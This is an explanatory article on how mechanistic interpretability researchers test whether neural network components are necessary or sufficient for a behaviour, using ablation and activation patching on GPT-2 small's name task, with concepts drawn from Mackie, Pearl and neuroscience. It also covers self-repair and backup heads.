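# Necessity and Sufficiency Tests of Neural Network Mechanisms

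## Two causal questions about a part of a network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. They often conclude that a particular part produces a particular behaviour. This is a causal claim, so they test it by interfering with the part while the network runs. To test whether the part is necessary, they remove its contribution and see whether the behaviour fails. To test whether it is sufficient, they supply its contribution where it was missing and see whether the behaviour appears.

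These experiments can give opposite results for the same part, even when done correctly, because the results depend on how that part combines with the others. Philosophers, statisticians and biologists met the same problem long before anyone studied the internals of language models, and most of the concepts come from them.

### Components, activations and the residual stream

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, takes in a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. It starts by turning each token into a list of numbers. Like most current language models, GPT-2 small is a transformer, which means the lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, for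 instance from an earlier name to the last word. The MLP block transforms the numbers at each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each, so 144 heads in all.

The components share a running total called the residual stream. Each component takes the current total as input and adds its output to it. If x is the stream that enters a layer's attention heads and h1(x) to h12(x) are the outputs of the 12 heads, then the stream that leaves them is x + h1(x) + … + h12(x). After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability.

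An activation is the set of numbers that a component outputs on a given input. Unlike activations, the network's weights stay the same for every text once training ends. Since the network is a computer program, an experimenter can add an instruction at any point in it, such as one that replaces a head's output with other numbers. This leaves earlier computations unchanged, and the program computes everything afterward from the altered stream. The new numbers might be zeros, the head's average output over many texts, or its output on a different text. Without interference, the program gives the same result each time it runs on the same text, so any change in the prediction comes from the overwriting.

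### A sentence with two names

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tried to trace one small behaviour through GPT-2 small from end to end. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should output "Mary". The task is called indirect object identification because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". A simple rule that solves it is to collect the names, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

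Their main measure was the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences the mean was 3.56, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. Logits are logarithmic, so a difference of 3.56 means "Mary" is about 35 times as probable as "John". But the right name got a probability of only 49% on average, and most of the remainder went to words that are neither name. The logit difference ignores those words and compares only the two names.

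The experiments also need a sentence where the behaviour is absent. Wang and colleagues kept the templates but used three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". No name repeats, so nothing marks out one person as the recipient. The sentence about Mary and John is the clean input, and the three-name sentence is the corrupted input. The heads that Wang and colleagues found to matter included three "name mover heads", which act at the end of the sentence and copy an earlier name into the prediction. Someone might say that one of these heads makes the model answer "Mary".

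### Necessity and sufficiency as experimental results

Experimenters call a component necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails when they remove the component's contribution and run the rest of the network on the same input. To test a name mover head, they run the network on the sentence about Mary and John, overwrite the head's output with numbers that carry no information about who the recipient is, and check whether the logit difference drops sharply.

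A component is sufficient if supplying its contribution where it was absent produces the behaviour. To test this, the experimenter runs the model on the three-name sentence, replaces the head's output with its output from the sentence about Mary and John, and checks whether the model now prefers "Mary" to "John". The results of both tests are a matter of degree. A measured effect might fall from 3.56 to 3.4 or all the way to zero, so someone has to decide how large a change counts as the behaviour failing.

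Logicians use "necessary" and "sufficient" differently from experimenters. On the standard account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*, "B is necessary for A" means the same as "A is sufficient for B". If being an elephant is sufficient for having a trunk, then having a trunk is necessary for being an elephant. The experimental terms are not equivalent in this way. If they were, a head that was sufficient for the answer "Mary" could never be active without the model answering "Mary", which is not what experimenters mean. The encyclopedia also reports a linguist's objection that the equivalence sounds wrong for causes even in ordinary English. For example, "If you touch me, I'll scream" does not make the scream a condition of the touch. One exception also refutes a logical claim, whereas an experimental claim covers only the inputs tested, with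 a particular replacement for the activation and the rest of the network working normally.

### Why a real cause can fail both tests

In *Causes and Conditions*, the philosopher J. L. Mackie (1965) imagines experts who investigate a house fire and conclude that a short circuit caused it. They seem right, even though they know that the short circuit was neither necessary nor sufficient for a fire. An overturned oil stove could have started one too, and the short circuit would not have started a fire if there had been no flammable material nearby, or if a sprinkler had been in the right place.

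Mackie proposed that such a cause is an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. The fire happens exactly when (A and X) or Y holds, where A is the short circuit, X is everything else A needs to start a fire (flammable material, no sprinkler), and Y covers all the other ways a fire can start. Saying that A caused this fire usually implies that A and X were present and Y was absent. Under those circumstances A was both necessary and sufficient, and Mackie offers this as a rough summary of what people mean by a cause.

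The formula applies to a network almost unchanged. Let A be the output of a name mover head, X the other processing that this output needs to produce the answer, and Y any separate route to the same answer. Suppose all three are present on the clean input and missing on the corrupted one. Removing A from the clean run doesn't change the answer, because Y still produces it. Supplying A to the corrupted run doesn't change the answer either, because X is missing. The head fails both tests, although together with X it forms a working route to the answer "Mary".

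When A-with-X and Y both operate, philosophers call it overdetermination. For example, if two stones hit a window at the same moment and either would have broken it, neither throw was necessary. Neither stone meets Mackie's requirement that Y be absent, and Mackie conceded that in special cases a cause may be a redundant part of what happened. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research has adopted the counterfactual theory of causation (the cause is whatever the effect would not have happened without) and therefore predictably misses certain causes altogether when several are independently sufficient.

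GPT-2 small has a similar redundancy. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. These other heads are backups, since they do not normally do that job, but a removal test would give the same result if they did.

### Two components joined by OR or by AND

The smallest example that shows the whole problem has two components, A and B, each either on or off. Both are on in the clean run, which produces the output, and off in the corrupted run, which does not. The table gives the result of testing A alone.

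| The output needs | Remove A from the clean run | Supply A to the corrupted run | Result for A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A OR B | B is still on, output stays | A is on, output appears | sufficient, not necessary |
| A AND B | A is off, output fails | B is still off, no output | necessary, not sufficient |

B gets the same result as A in each row. An experimenter who only removes components, one at a time, will conclude that no part of the OR network is responsible for its output, though removing A and B together destroys it. An experimenter who only supplies components will reach the same wrong conclusion about the AND network. Someone who removes A from the AND network and sees the output vanish may make the opposite mistake, and conclude that A is the whole mechanism and never look for B.

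The results depend on which other parts are active as well as on the rule. In the AND network, if B is already on, supplying A produces the output, so A counts as sufficient. In the OR network, if B has already been removed, removing A eliminates the output, so A counts as necessary. The choice of corrupted input determines how many of the parts that work with A stay active. A prompt that differs from the clean one by a single name may leave most of them on, while a prompt on another subject may turn them all off.

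The same mismatch can occur when components have graded outputs instead of on-off ones. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a version for such components when they feed into a common receiver. Patching a component here means giving it the value it had on a matched input. The effect of patching depends on the difference between the component's values on the two inputs, while the effect of ablation depends on its value on one of them. Neither quantity limits the other without further assumptions. In the paper's example of sufficiency without necessity, the receiver flips if its input shifts by 1. Removing any single component shifts the input by only 1/2, so the receiver doesn't flip, but patching any single component shifts it enough to flip the receiver. A researcher who ran only the ablation would see a component that looks dispensable,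 and one who ran only the patch would see it restore more than it should.

### Pearl's two probabilities

Over thousands of prompts, a component will be necessary on some and not on others. The computer scientist Judea Pearl supplied the measures for this situation. Let X = 1 mean that the supposed cause is present and Y = 1 that the effect occurs, and write Y(X=0) for the value Y would take if someone set X to 0. Pearl, in *Probabilities of causation*, defines the probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) as follows:

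PN = P[ Y(X=0) = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1 ]

PS = P[ Y(X=1) = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0 ]

The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that the effect would have failed without the cause, in cases where both occurred. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the probability that the cause would have produced the effect, in cases where both were absent. To estimate PN by removal, researchers collect the runs in which the component is active and the behaviour occurs, overwrite the component in each, and count how often the behaviour fails. To estimate PS by insertion, they collect the runs in which the component is inactive and the behaviour is missing, supply the component's contribution, and count how often the behaviour appears. Because PN and PS concern different sets of runs, removals on clean prompts can leave PS unknown, however many are performed.

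Suppose that A and B in the toy network switch on independently, each with probability 1/2. In the OR network, removing A changes the output only if B is off, which happens in half the runs where A is on, so PN is 1/2. PS is 1. In the AND network, PN is 1, and PS is 1/2 because supplying A turns the output on only if B is already on. Now suppose that the same feature of the prompt drives both components, so that they are always on or off together. PN in the OR network and PS in the AND network both drop to 0, which gives the table above. Matched clean and corrupted prompts tend to create this second situation because they switch a whole set of components at once.

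*Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) works through a more familiar AND case, a fire that needs both a struck match and oxygen. Each is fully necessary. But the match's probability of sufficiency is roughly the probability that oxygen is present, which is close to 1, and the oxygen's is roughly the probability that someone strikes a match, which is close to 0. The fire requires both in the same way, so the difference comes entirely from how common the other condition is. A head will look sufficient for the same reason if the other components it needs are active on nearly every prompt.

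In an example from the same paper, oxygen and a struck match always occur together, each present half the time. Striking a match in randomly chosen cases would start a fire half the time, an average effect of 50%. But the cases with no struck match and no fire also have no oxygen, so striking a match would not have started a fire in any of them, and the probability of sufficiency (PS) is zero.

Pearl proved that adding an independent alternative cause leaves PS unchanged, so a backup component in a network can lower PN without affecting PS. He also proved that adding an independent inhibitor leaves PN unchanged, so an extra requirement downstream can lower PS without affecting PN. A low score on one measure is therefore weak evidence about the other.

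Epidemiologists, for whom Pearl developed much of this, usually cannot measure either probability directly, because nobody can observe the same person both exposed and unexposed. Pearl shows that frequencies of exposure and disease do not in general determine PN. With a network, the experimenter can run the same prompt with the component intact and with its activation replaced. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects that necessity is a claim about a specific input and so requires a model of what stays fixed when the component is removed. The network's own program is close to being that model, provided the experimenter states what replaced the activation and records the results for each prompt separately.

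Averaging over prompts loses this advantage. If the mean logit difference falls by half, every prompt may have lost half of its margin, or half of the prompts may have failed outright. Pearl gives the extreme example of a player who guesses the toss of a fair coin. Guessing heads and guessing tails both win half the time, so the choice has no average effect, yet every winner would have lost with the other guess. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), an experiment on models that handle both images and text, avoids the problem by scoring each example separately. An example passes the necessity test if replacing the chosen components disrupts the original answer, and passes the sufficiency test if restoring them recovers a correct one. The paper reports the share of examples that pass each test and the share that pass both.

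### The same pair of tests in biology

Biologists have run these experiments for decades. To test necessity, they destroy a patch of brain tissue (a lesion) or disable a gene (a knockout). To test sufficiency, they stimulate the neurons, or make the gene active at a time or place where it is normally inactive. In the late 1970s, two neurobiologists proposed defining a command neuron as a cell whose activity is both necessary and sufficient for a specific behaviour, as Kupfermann and Weiss (1990) recall in *The Concept of the Concept of Command Neurons*.

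Tests of necessity and sufficiency can give different results in brains, as they do in the toy network. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* gives the example of the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. Researchers had argued in several studies that it is not necessary for retrieving a memory, but it can be sufficient. Anyone who planned experiments from those studies alone could have missed this.

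Motojiro Yoshihara and Motoyuki Yoshihara argued in 2018 that biologists should stop writing "necessary and sufficient". Nature's *The phrase ‘necessary and sufficient’ blamed for flawed neuroscience* (2018) describes their case. The fruit-fly gene eyeless is necessary for a retina to develop but not logically sufficient, because many other genes and factors are also required, yet biologists often call it both. The Yoshiharas held that this usage is harmful as well as imprecise. Taken strictly, the double criterion disqualifies nearly every candidate for a command neuron, including the Mauthner cell, which drives a fast escape reflex in fish and amphibians. They proposed "indispensable and inducing" instead.

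Gomez-Marin (2017), in *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*, calls it "at best, misleading" to say that a necessary and sufficient circuit explains a behaviour. On this view, activating a circuit shows that an experimenter can produce the behaviour in one context, in an animal where everything else the behaviour needs is already in place. It does not show what normally causes the behaviour.

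Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, replied that geneticists use the two words as shorthand for the results of two manipulations and never meant them as a definition in logic. No biologist thinks that a gene in a test tube of water will grow anything. They seem right about the wording, and the same defence covers interpretability researchers who say which experiment they ran. The defence is weaker against Gomez-Marin's objection, because a reader who knows that sufficiency depends on background conditions may still not know what those conditions were. Grace Lindsay makes this point in The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study of complex systems*. She writes that "Sufficiency is always a conditional claim", and that neuroscientists almost never know the full set of conditions, which means they know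 little about what Mackie calls X, even when they have found A.

Anderson and Sternberg also acknowledge a weakness in experiments on groups of cells. If stimulating a population triggers a behaviour and silencing the same population blocks it, different cells may be responsible for the two results. The same problem can arise with a group of attention heads, though there the experimenter can at least test the heads one at a time.

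They also distinguish between permissive and instructive factors. A car needs both petrol, a permissive factor, and its accelerator, an instructive one, but only pressing the accelerator makes it go faster; a fuller tank does not. Removal tests can't distinguish the two, because the car stops without either. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small could still do the name task after they knocked out any single MLP block except the first. The first block is therefore necessary, but it may be only a permissive factor that the model needs for reading any text.

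### The direction of a patch

Ablation tests necessity because it replaces an activation with an uninformative value, which can only remove a contribution. Activation patching replaces an activation with the one that the same component had on another input. What it tests depends on which input supplies the activation and which one receives it. Interpretability researchers use the shorthand that ablation tests necessity and activation patching tests sufficiency, which leaves out this dependence.

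Denoising tests sufficiency by writing a clean activation into a corrupted run, which supplies something that was missing. Noising writes a corrupted activation into a clean run, which removes the information that distinguished the clean input. It tests necessity, much as ablation does.

Recent work still uses the shorthand. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* pairs patching with sufficiency and ablation with necessity throughout its theorem, which is correct for the patch it defines but not for patching in general. In a case study, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* says patching identifies "only a sufficient (but not necessary) control handle", then recommends patching in both directions, crediting Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) with the advice. The case study's formal condition is only that the patch changes the model's average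 output. A patch that destroys the behaviour meets this condition as well as one that produces it, so the condition cannot establish sufficiency unless the direction is known.

In steering, the experimenter adds a chosen pattern of numbers to the activations without taking it from a particular run. Steering is a sufficiency test when the question is whether a behaviour appears. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that ablation suggests necessity "on a distribution" and steering suggests sufficiency "in a context". An added pattern may produce the behaviour while bypassing the computation that would normally create the pattern. Gomez-Marin made the same complaint about stimulated neurons.

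To find the name mover heads, Wang and colleagues ran the model on sentences like the one about Mary and John and replaced what each head sent directly to the output with what it sent on the three-name version. For three heads, the logit difference dropped sharply. This drop is evidence that the model needed what those heads were sending, because the corrupted activations went into clean runs. The shorthand would wrongly lead a reader to conclude that the heads are sufficient, since the method is a form of patching. Testing whether the heads could produce the answer "Mary" by themselves would require putting their clean outputs into the run on the three-name sentence.

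## Ablation experiments: what happens when a part is removed

Ablation is the most direct test of necessity. Later layers still take input from an ablated component, so researchers have to replace its output with some value. They have used several replacement values, and the component's measured importance can vary severalfold depending on the choice.

### Choosing a replacement value

Suppose an attention head outputs a single number, which is 10 when the first name in the sentence is the right answer and 12 when the second name is. Later layers choose the first name if the number is below 11 and the second if it is above.

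Zero ablation replaces the number with 0. This removes the information about which name is right, but also the roughly 11 that the head contributes on every sentence. The later layers have never received a 0 from this head, and it would affect them like an extreme case of "first name". Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results in GPT-2 small, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a fixed offset.

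Mean ablation uses the component's average over a reference set of inputs. In the example, this average is 11 if both answers are equally common. Mean ablation removes whatever varies across the reference set and keeps whatever stays constant, so the reference set determines what the experiment tests. Every sentence in the name task repeats a name. If a head signals this repetition, an average over those sentences still contains the signal. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over the three-name sentences, in which no name repeats. They averaged separately for each template, so that the word at each position kept its grammatical role.

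Resample ablation replaces the head's activation with its activation on another input chosen at random, here either 10 or 12. Unlike 0, these are values the head actually produces. But the replacement contains specific information about the wrong sentence. In the example, it would be right by chance half the time and would otherwise give the later layers information that favors the wrong name.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement can harm performance. Deletion is the loss of information that the model was using. Spoofing is the harm that the new value does, either because the model treats the input as a different input or because the value conflicts with what the other components carry. Only deletion shows how much the model needed the component. To reduce spoofing, they proposed optimal ablation, which replaces the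 activation with the constant a* that keeps the model's predictions closest to those of the intact model:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L( M(x, a), M(x) ) over prompts x

M(x) is the intact model's output on a prompt, M(x, a) is its output when the component is fixed at a, and L measures how far apart they are. Li and Janson find a* by starting from the mean and adjusting it by gradient descent. Because a* is the same for every prompt, it carries no information about any particular one. Zero, mean and resample ablation also choose their replacement independently of the prompt, and none of them can do less damage than a*, so any extra damage they do must come from spoofing.

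Other ablation methods did much more damage than optimal ablation. On the name task in GPT-2 small, Li and Janson found that for the median head or MLP block, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. The choice of method also affected which components looked important. They compared each method's ranking with a ranking from matched prompts with the names changed. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

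Optimal ablation, like replacing a component's output with its average over the task's own sentences, can preserve information that is the same on every prompt, such as the fact that a name repeats. A small effect then shows only that the model does not need the parts of the component's output that vary between prompts.

### How ablation misses a part that matters

A false negative occurs when a component contributes to a behaviour but removing it changes little, because something else makes up for the loss. For example, knocking out all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%. Most types of head in the circuit had several copies, so Wang and colleagues had tried this to see whether they had missed any. They then repeated their search on the damaged model for heads that now acted directly on the output, and called the eight with the most influence "backup name movers".

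Before the knockout, four of these heads resembled the name movers, two copied both names equally, one mostly copied the first mention of the wrong name, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues suspected that the compensation came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation. They gave the model 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed. Its total effect is the change in that logit when they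 ablate the layer and let later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers that depend on it.

McGrath and colleagues found that when they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP blocks that normally lower the logit of the top answer also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, the two together restored about 70% of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues therefore warned against concluding from a weak ablation effect that a component is unimportant.

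The response of the MLP blocks shows that a model can compensate for a removed component without another component taking over its function. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the correct token's logit, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes this subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work from whole layers to single heads, and from narrow tasks to ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit after ablation minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair after ablating many of the heads in the later layers of several model families. The repair was usually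 partial and varied greatly from token to token, and on some tokens the model did better without the head.

Part of the repair came from arithmetic that researchers often ignore. Before GPT-2 and similar models convert the final residual stream into logits, they divide it by a scaling factor S that is proportional to its overall size, a step called LayerNorm. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller. The scaling factor drops from S to S′, and every logit grows. If D is the change in the head's direct effect, then with no other later components involved:

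change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × D

If the original logit is 10, a head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so a 2% change in scale hides more than a third of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimated that LayerNorm offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard the figure as rough. For one head they studied closely, resample ablation gave an S/S′ above 1 on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most, and zero ablation did so on all of them. They advise experimenters to avoid zero ablation or hold S at its original value.

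They were not too worried about searches for circuits, which only have to sort components into important and unimportant. The most important components stand out so clearly that partial repair rarely hides them. The risk is greater for borderline components, and on narrow tasks where the repair is almost complete, such as the name task.

### Are backups dormant or already active?

In 2026, researchers disagreed about what backup components do before anyone removes anything. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, published in July, treat them as dormant parts that become important only after a removal. In the OR network, A and B are both on in the clean run. A dormant backup for A would instead stay off for as long as A works. Ablating it in the intact network would change nothing, and neither would ablating a component with no role at all. Gong and colleagues prove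 that the two can be identical in activation, gradient and ablation effect, in which case no score based on those measurements can distinguish them. Their method ablates each candidate twice, once with a known set of components in place and once with that set already removed:

growth = (effect of removing the candidate after the set is gone) − (effect of removing it while the set is present)

The method measures each effect across the whole vocabulary, giving more weight to tokens that are more probable under the intact model, so it does not require a known correct answer.

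On the name task, the known set consisted of the three name movers. Removing them lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the eight documented backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Gong and colleagues ranked all the other heads by how much their direct contribution grew. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best score that used only the intact model. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because Wang and colleagues had picked the eight backups by their influence after a knockout.

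Gong and colleagues' controls are better evidence. They generated 5,000 random sets of three heads and selected the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much damage their removal did. When they removed these sets instead of the name movers, a backup outranked another head only 40% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the name movers and not to damage in general. In another test, they removed the name movers and froze the eight backups at their outputs from the intact run, so the backups could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, which shows that at least part of the compensation passes through these heads.

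Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argued in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) that the compensating components are active all along. Removing a component gives only one measurement, which cannot distinguish a component that switches on after a loss from one that always responds in proportion to its input. To tell the two apart, they changed the signal gradually. They asked four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, to judge statements true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed in a single fact and had opposite answers. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict.

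Let a be a core neuron's activation on a statement and a′ its activation on the partner. Ahmad and colleagues replaced the activation with

m − (λ/2) × Δ, where m = (a + a′)/2 and Δ = a′ − a

The number λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal activation, at λ = −1 it has the partner's, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between them and favours neither verdict. At each dose, they measured the contribution E of other directions in the network, mostly single neurons. They did this by swapping a direction's activation for the one it had on the partner statement and recording how much the logit difference between the right and wrong verdicts fell. A positive E means that the direction supports the right verdict, and a negative E means that it opposes it. The contributions roughly followed a straight line:

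E(λ) = own + γλ

Here *own* is the direction's contribution when the core is neutral, and γ is how strongly the core influences the direction. Ahmad and colleagues call the direction a relay if γ is positive, because it passes on the core's signal, and a counterweight if γ is negative, because it opposes that signal.

For one Gemma neuron on true statements, own was −0.33 and γ was −0.73. In the intact model this neuron contributes −0.33 − 0.73 = −1.06, so it opposes the right verdict. It contributes −0.33 with the core neutral and +0.40 with the core fully reversed. Neutralising the core makes the neuron oppose the right verdict less strongly, which raises its contribution by 0.73. An experimenter who saw this rise might mistake the neuron for a backup.

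The core could influence 81 of the directions. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues had chosen the directions because their outputs promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ among other directions. They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and then tested them at ½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variation at the new doses, depending on the model. Because the new doses lie between the old ones, the test shows that the response is smooth, but not that it is exactly straight. In the paper's comparison, joining neighbouring measurements predicted the new ones better than the fitted line did. A smooth response is still evidence against a backup that stays off until the signal falls below some threshold.

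On this account, the usual ablation methods all apply a dose that the experimenter didn't choose. Replacing an activation with the value v corresponds to a dose of λ = 2(m − v)/Δ, which changes from prompt to prompt and becomes very large when Δ is small. On the name task, Ahmad and colleagues calculated the doses for two of the name movers, L9H6 and L9H9 (heads 6 and 9 of layer 9, counting from 0). The straight line holds only for doses between −1 and 1, and mean ablation fell outside that range for 40% of prompt pairs with L9H6 and 8% with L9H9.

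They then varied the dose to L9H6 and L9H9 together and measured the ten heads of the published circuit that lie in later layers. Seven responded linearly, all as counterweights. L10H7 had by far the steepest slope, −0.89. It is a "negative name mover", a head that lowers the logit of whatever name it attends to. Five of the seven were backup name movers, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. Two other backups, L10H1 and L10H6, did not measurably respond.

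A negative slope is consistent with both accounts. If a dormant backup's contribution rises steadily from zero as the name movers' signal fades, its slope is also negative, with own equal to −γ. The accounts differ on the backup's contribution in the intact model, which should be zero if the backup is dormant and negative if it opposes the name movers.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured this for individual heads. They replaced each head's activation with its activation on a three-name sentence and recorded the fall in the logit difference, both with the name movers in place and with them ablated. The results varied widely between the documented backups:

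| Backup head | Effect with the name movers in place | Effect with the name movers ablated | Closest description |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L10H2 | +0.05 | +0.31 | nearly dormant |
| L11H2 | −0.36 | +0.24 | counterweight |
| L10H10, L10H1, L9H0 | about the same in both conditions | about the same in both conditions | neither |

The three heads in the last row are among the four that most resemble name movers. If they compensated for the loss of the name movers, their effects should have grown after the knockout, but they changed by at most 0.02. These heads may be additional name movers. Rushing and Nanda had noticed that backup heads sometimes move names in ordinary text. The original search could not distinguish backups from additional name movers because it selected heads by their influence after the knockout, whether or not that influence was new.

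The eight backups therefore differ in kind, and each account fits some of them. The figures from Gong and colleagues are consistent with this. Together, the backups contributed 0.57 before any removal, so they were not fully dormant, and their net effect was helpful.

### When removal damages the whole network

Ablation can also produce a false positive, when removing a component destroys a behaviour even though the component has no specific role in it. This happens when the component is a permissive factor. For example, if a language model needs an MLP block to process any text, it will fail every test once the block is removed.

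The harm may also come partly from the components that remain. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the activations of all 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit with activations from three-name sentences, and the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they did the same to all 144 heads in the model, it fell by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit help the model when the circuit is intact, but shift its output toward the wrong name when the circuit is ablated. The 4.75 drop therefore includes harm from these heads as well as the loss of the circuit's contribution.

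Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested how often circuits are specific to their task. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the name task, a multiple-choice test about colours, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every head and MLP block with an attribution method that estimates the effect of patching it. They kept the top 10% of components for each example, and defined the task's circuit as the components kept in at least half of the examples.

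They then set the whole circuit to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. Removing that many components would harm almost any task, so they also removed a random set from outside the circuit, with the same number of heads and the same number of MLP blocks. They defined necessity as the extra loss from removing the circuit:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

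If accuracy is 80% in the intact model, 50% with the random set removed and 10% with the circuit removed, then necessity is (50 − 10)/80 = 0.5. Without the random-set control, an experimenter would attribute the whole 70-point loss to the circuit, although 30 points of it come from removing any set of that size and type.

Most circuits of heads and MLP blocks passed this test, with Boolean logic the main exception. But when Li and Subramani removed the circuits of other tasks instead, the harm was nearly as great. The loss from removing a task's own circuit exceeded the average loss from removing one of the other five by 0.7 percentage points with one attribution method (EAP-IG) and 5.4 points with another (RelP). A researcher who tested only the addition circuit on addition could not notice this.

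The circuits did similar damage because they contained many of the same parts. With EAP-IG, the circuits for two different tasks shared, on average, 56% of the components found in either. In one Llama model, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of these were MLP blocks. The random control cannot detect this overlap. It matches the circuit in size and component type, but it is drawn only from outside the circuit, so it leaves out the components that every task needs.

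The same test on individual neurons gave gaps of 29.4 points with EAP-IG and 26.8 points with RelP, so these circuits were much more specific, but they were also far less consistent. With EAP-IG, the shared circuit typically accounted for 88.6% of the heads and MLP blocks that mattered on a given example, but only 3.9% of the neurons. A neuron-level circuit can therefore be necessary for a task and specific to it, yet leave out most of the neurons that matter on any one prompt. Li and Subramani also tested directions from a sparse autoencoder on one Gemma model, and these behaved much like neurons.

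There were exceptions in both directions. Removing the neuron-level circuit for the name task did not change accuracy on it. On addition, the heads and MLP blocks outside the other task's circuit were fairly specific to addition, and removing them eliminated 95% of accuracy on it but 25% on the other tasks. The overall pattern held when Li and Subramani switched from zero ablation to mean ablation, so it does not depend on setting activations to zero. The choice of attribution method matters more. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task overlapped by only 23% on average, less than the circuits for two different tasks overlapped under EAP-IG alone.

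Gong and colleagues used matched sets of heads as a control. This is stricter than using a random set of the same size, because removing the matched sets did as much damage as removing the name movers. They also checked whether their knockouts changed the model's predictions on unrelated text. Neither check is difficult, and together they address both sources of false positives, which are damage from any large removal and damage to parts that every task needs.

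### What a controlled ablation supports

Suppose a researcher replaces a head's output with its average over the three-name sentences, and the logit difference falls sharply, but the model still performs well on other tasks and on ordinary text. Suppose also that the same replacement in comparable heads has little effect. The researcher can then say that, on sentences like those tested, GPT-2 small needs information from the first head that the average does not supply. This is evidence that the head is necessary, but it does not show that the head is sufficient.

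The size of the drop also doesn't measure how much the head contributes. Gong and colleagues found that removing the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from removing each group separately. Assigning credit based on single removals would have left much of that damage unexplained.

If the logit difference barely changes, this shows only that the model can do the task without the head. To claim that the intact model does not use the head, the researcher should also show that the head's direct effect is small, and that removing the head still has little effect when later components are frozen or likely substitutes are removed. Testing every combination of heads soon becomes impractical, since 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

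## Activation patching in two directions

Unlike ablation, activation patching replaces a component's activation with one from a chosen partner prompt, so the experimenter knows which difference between the prompts the patch can introduce. The two directions, noising and denoising, often give very different results for the same component.

### Three runs for each patch

To patch one attention head in GPT-2 small, an experimenter first runs the model without intervening, once on the clean sentence about Mary and John and once on the corrupted three-name sentence, and stores the head's output each time.

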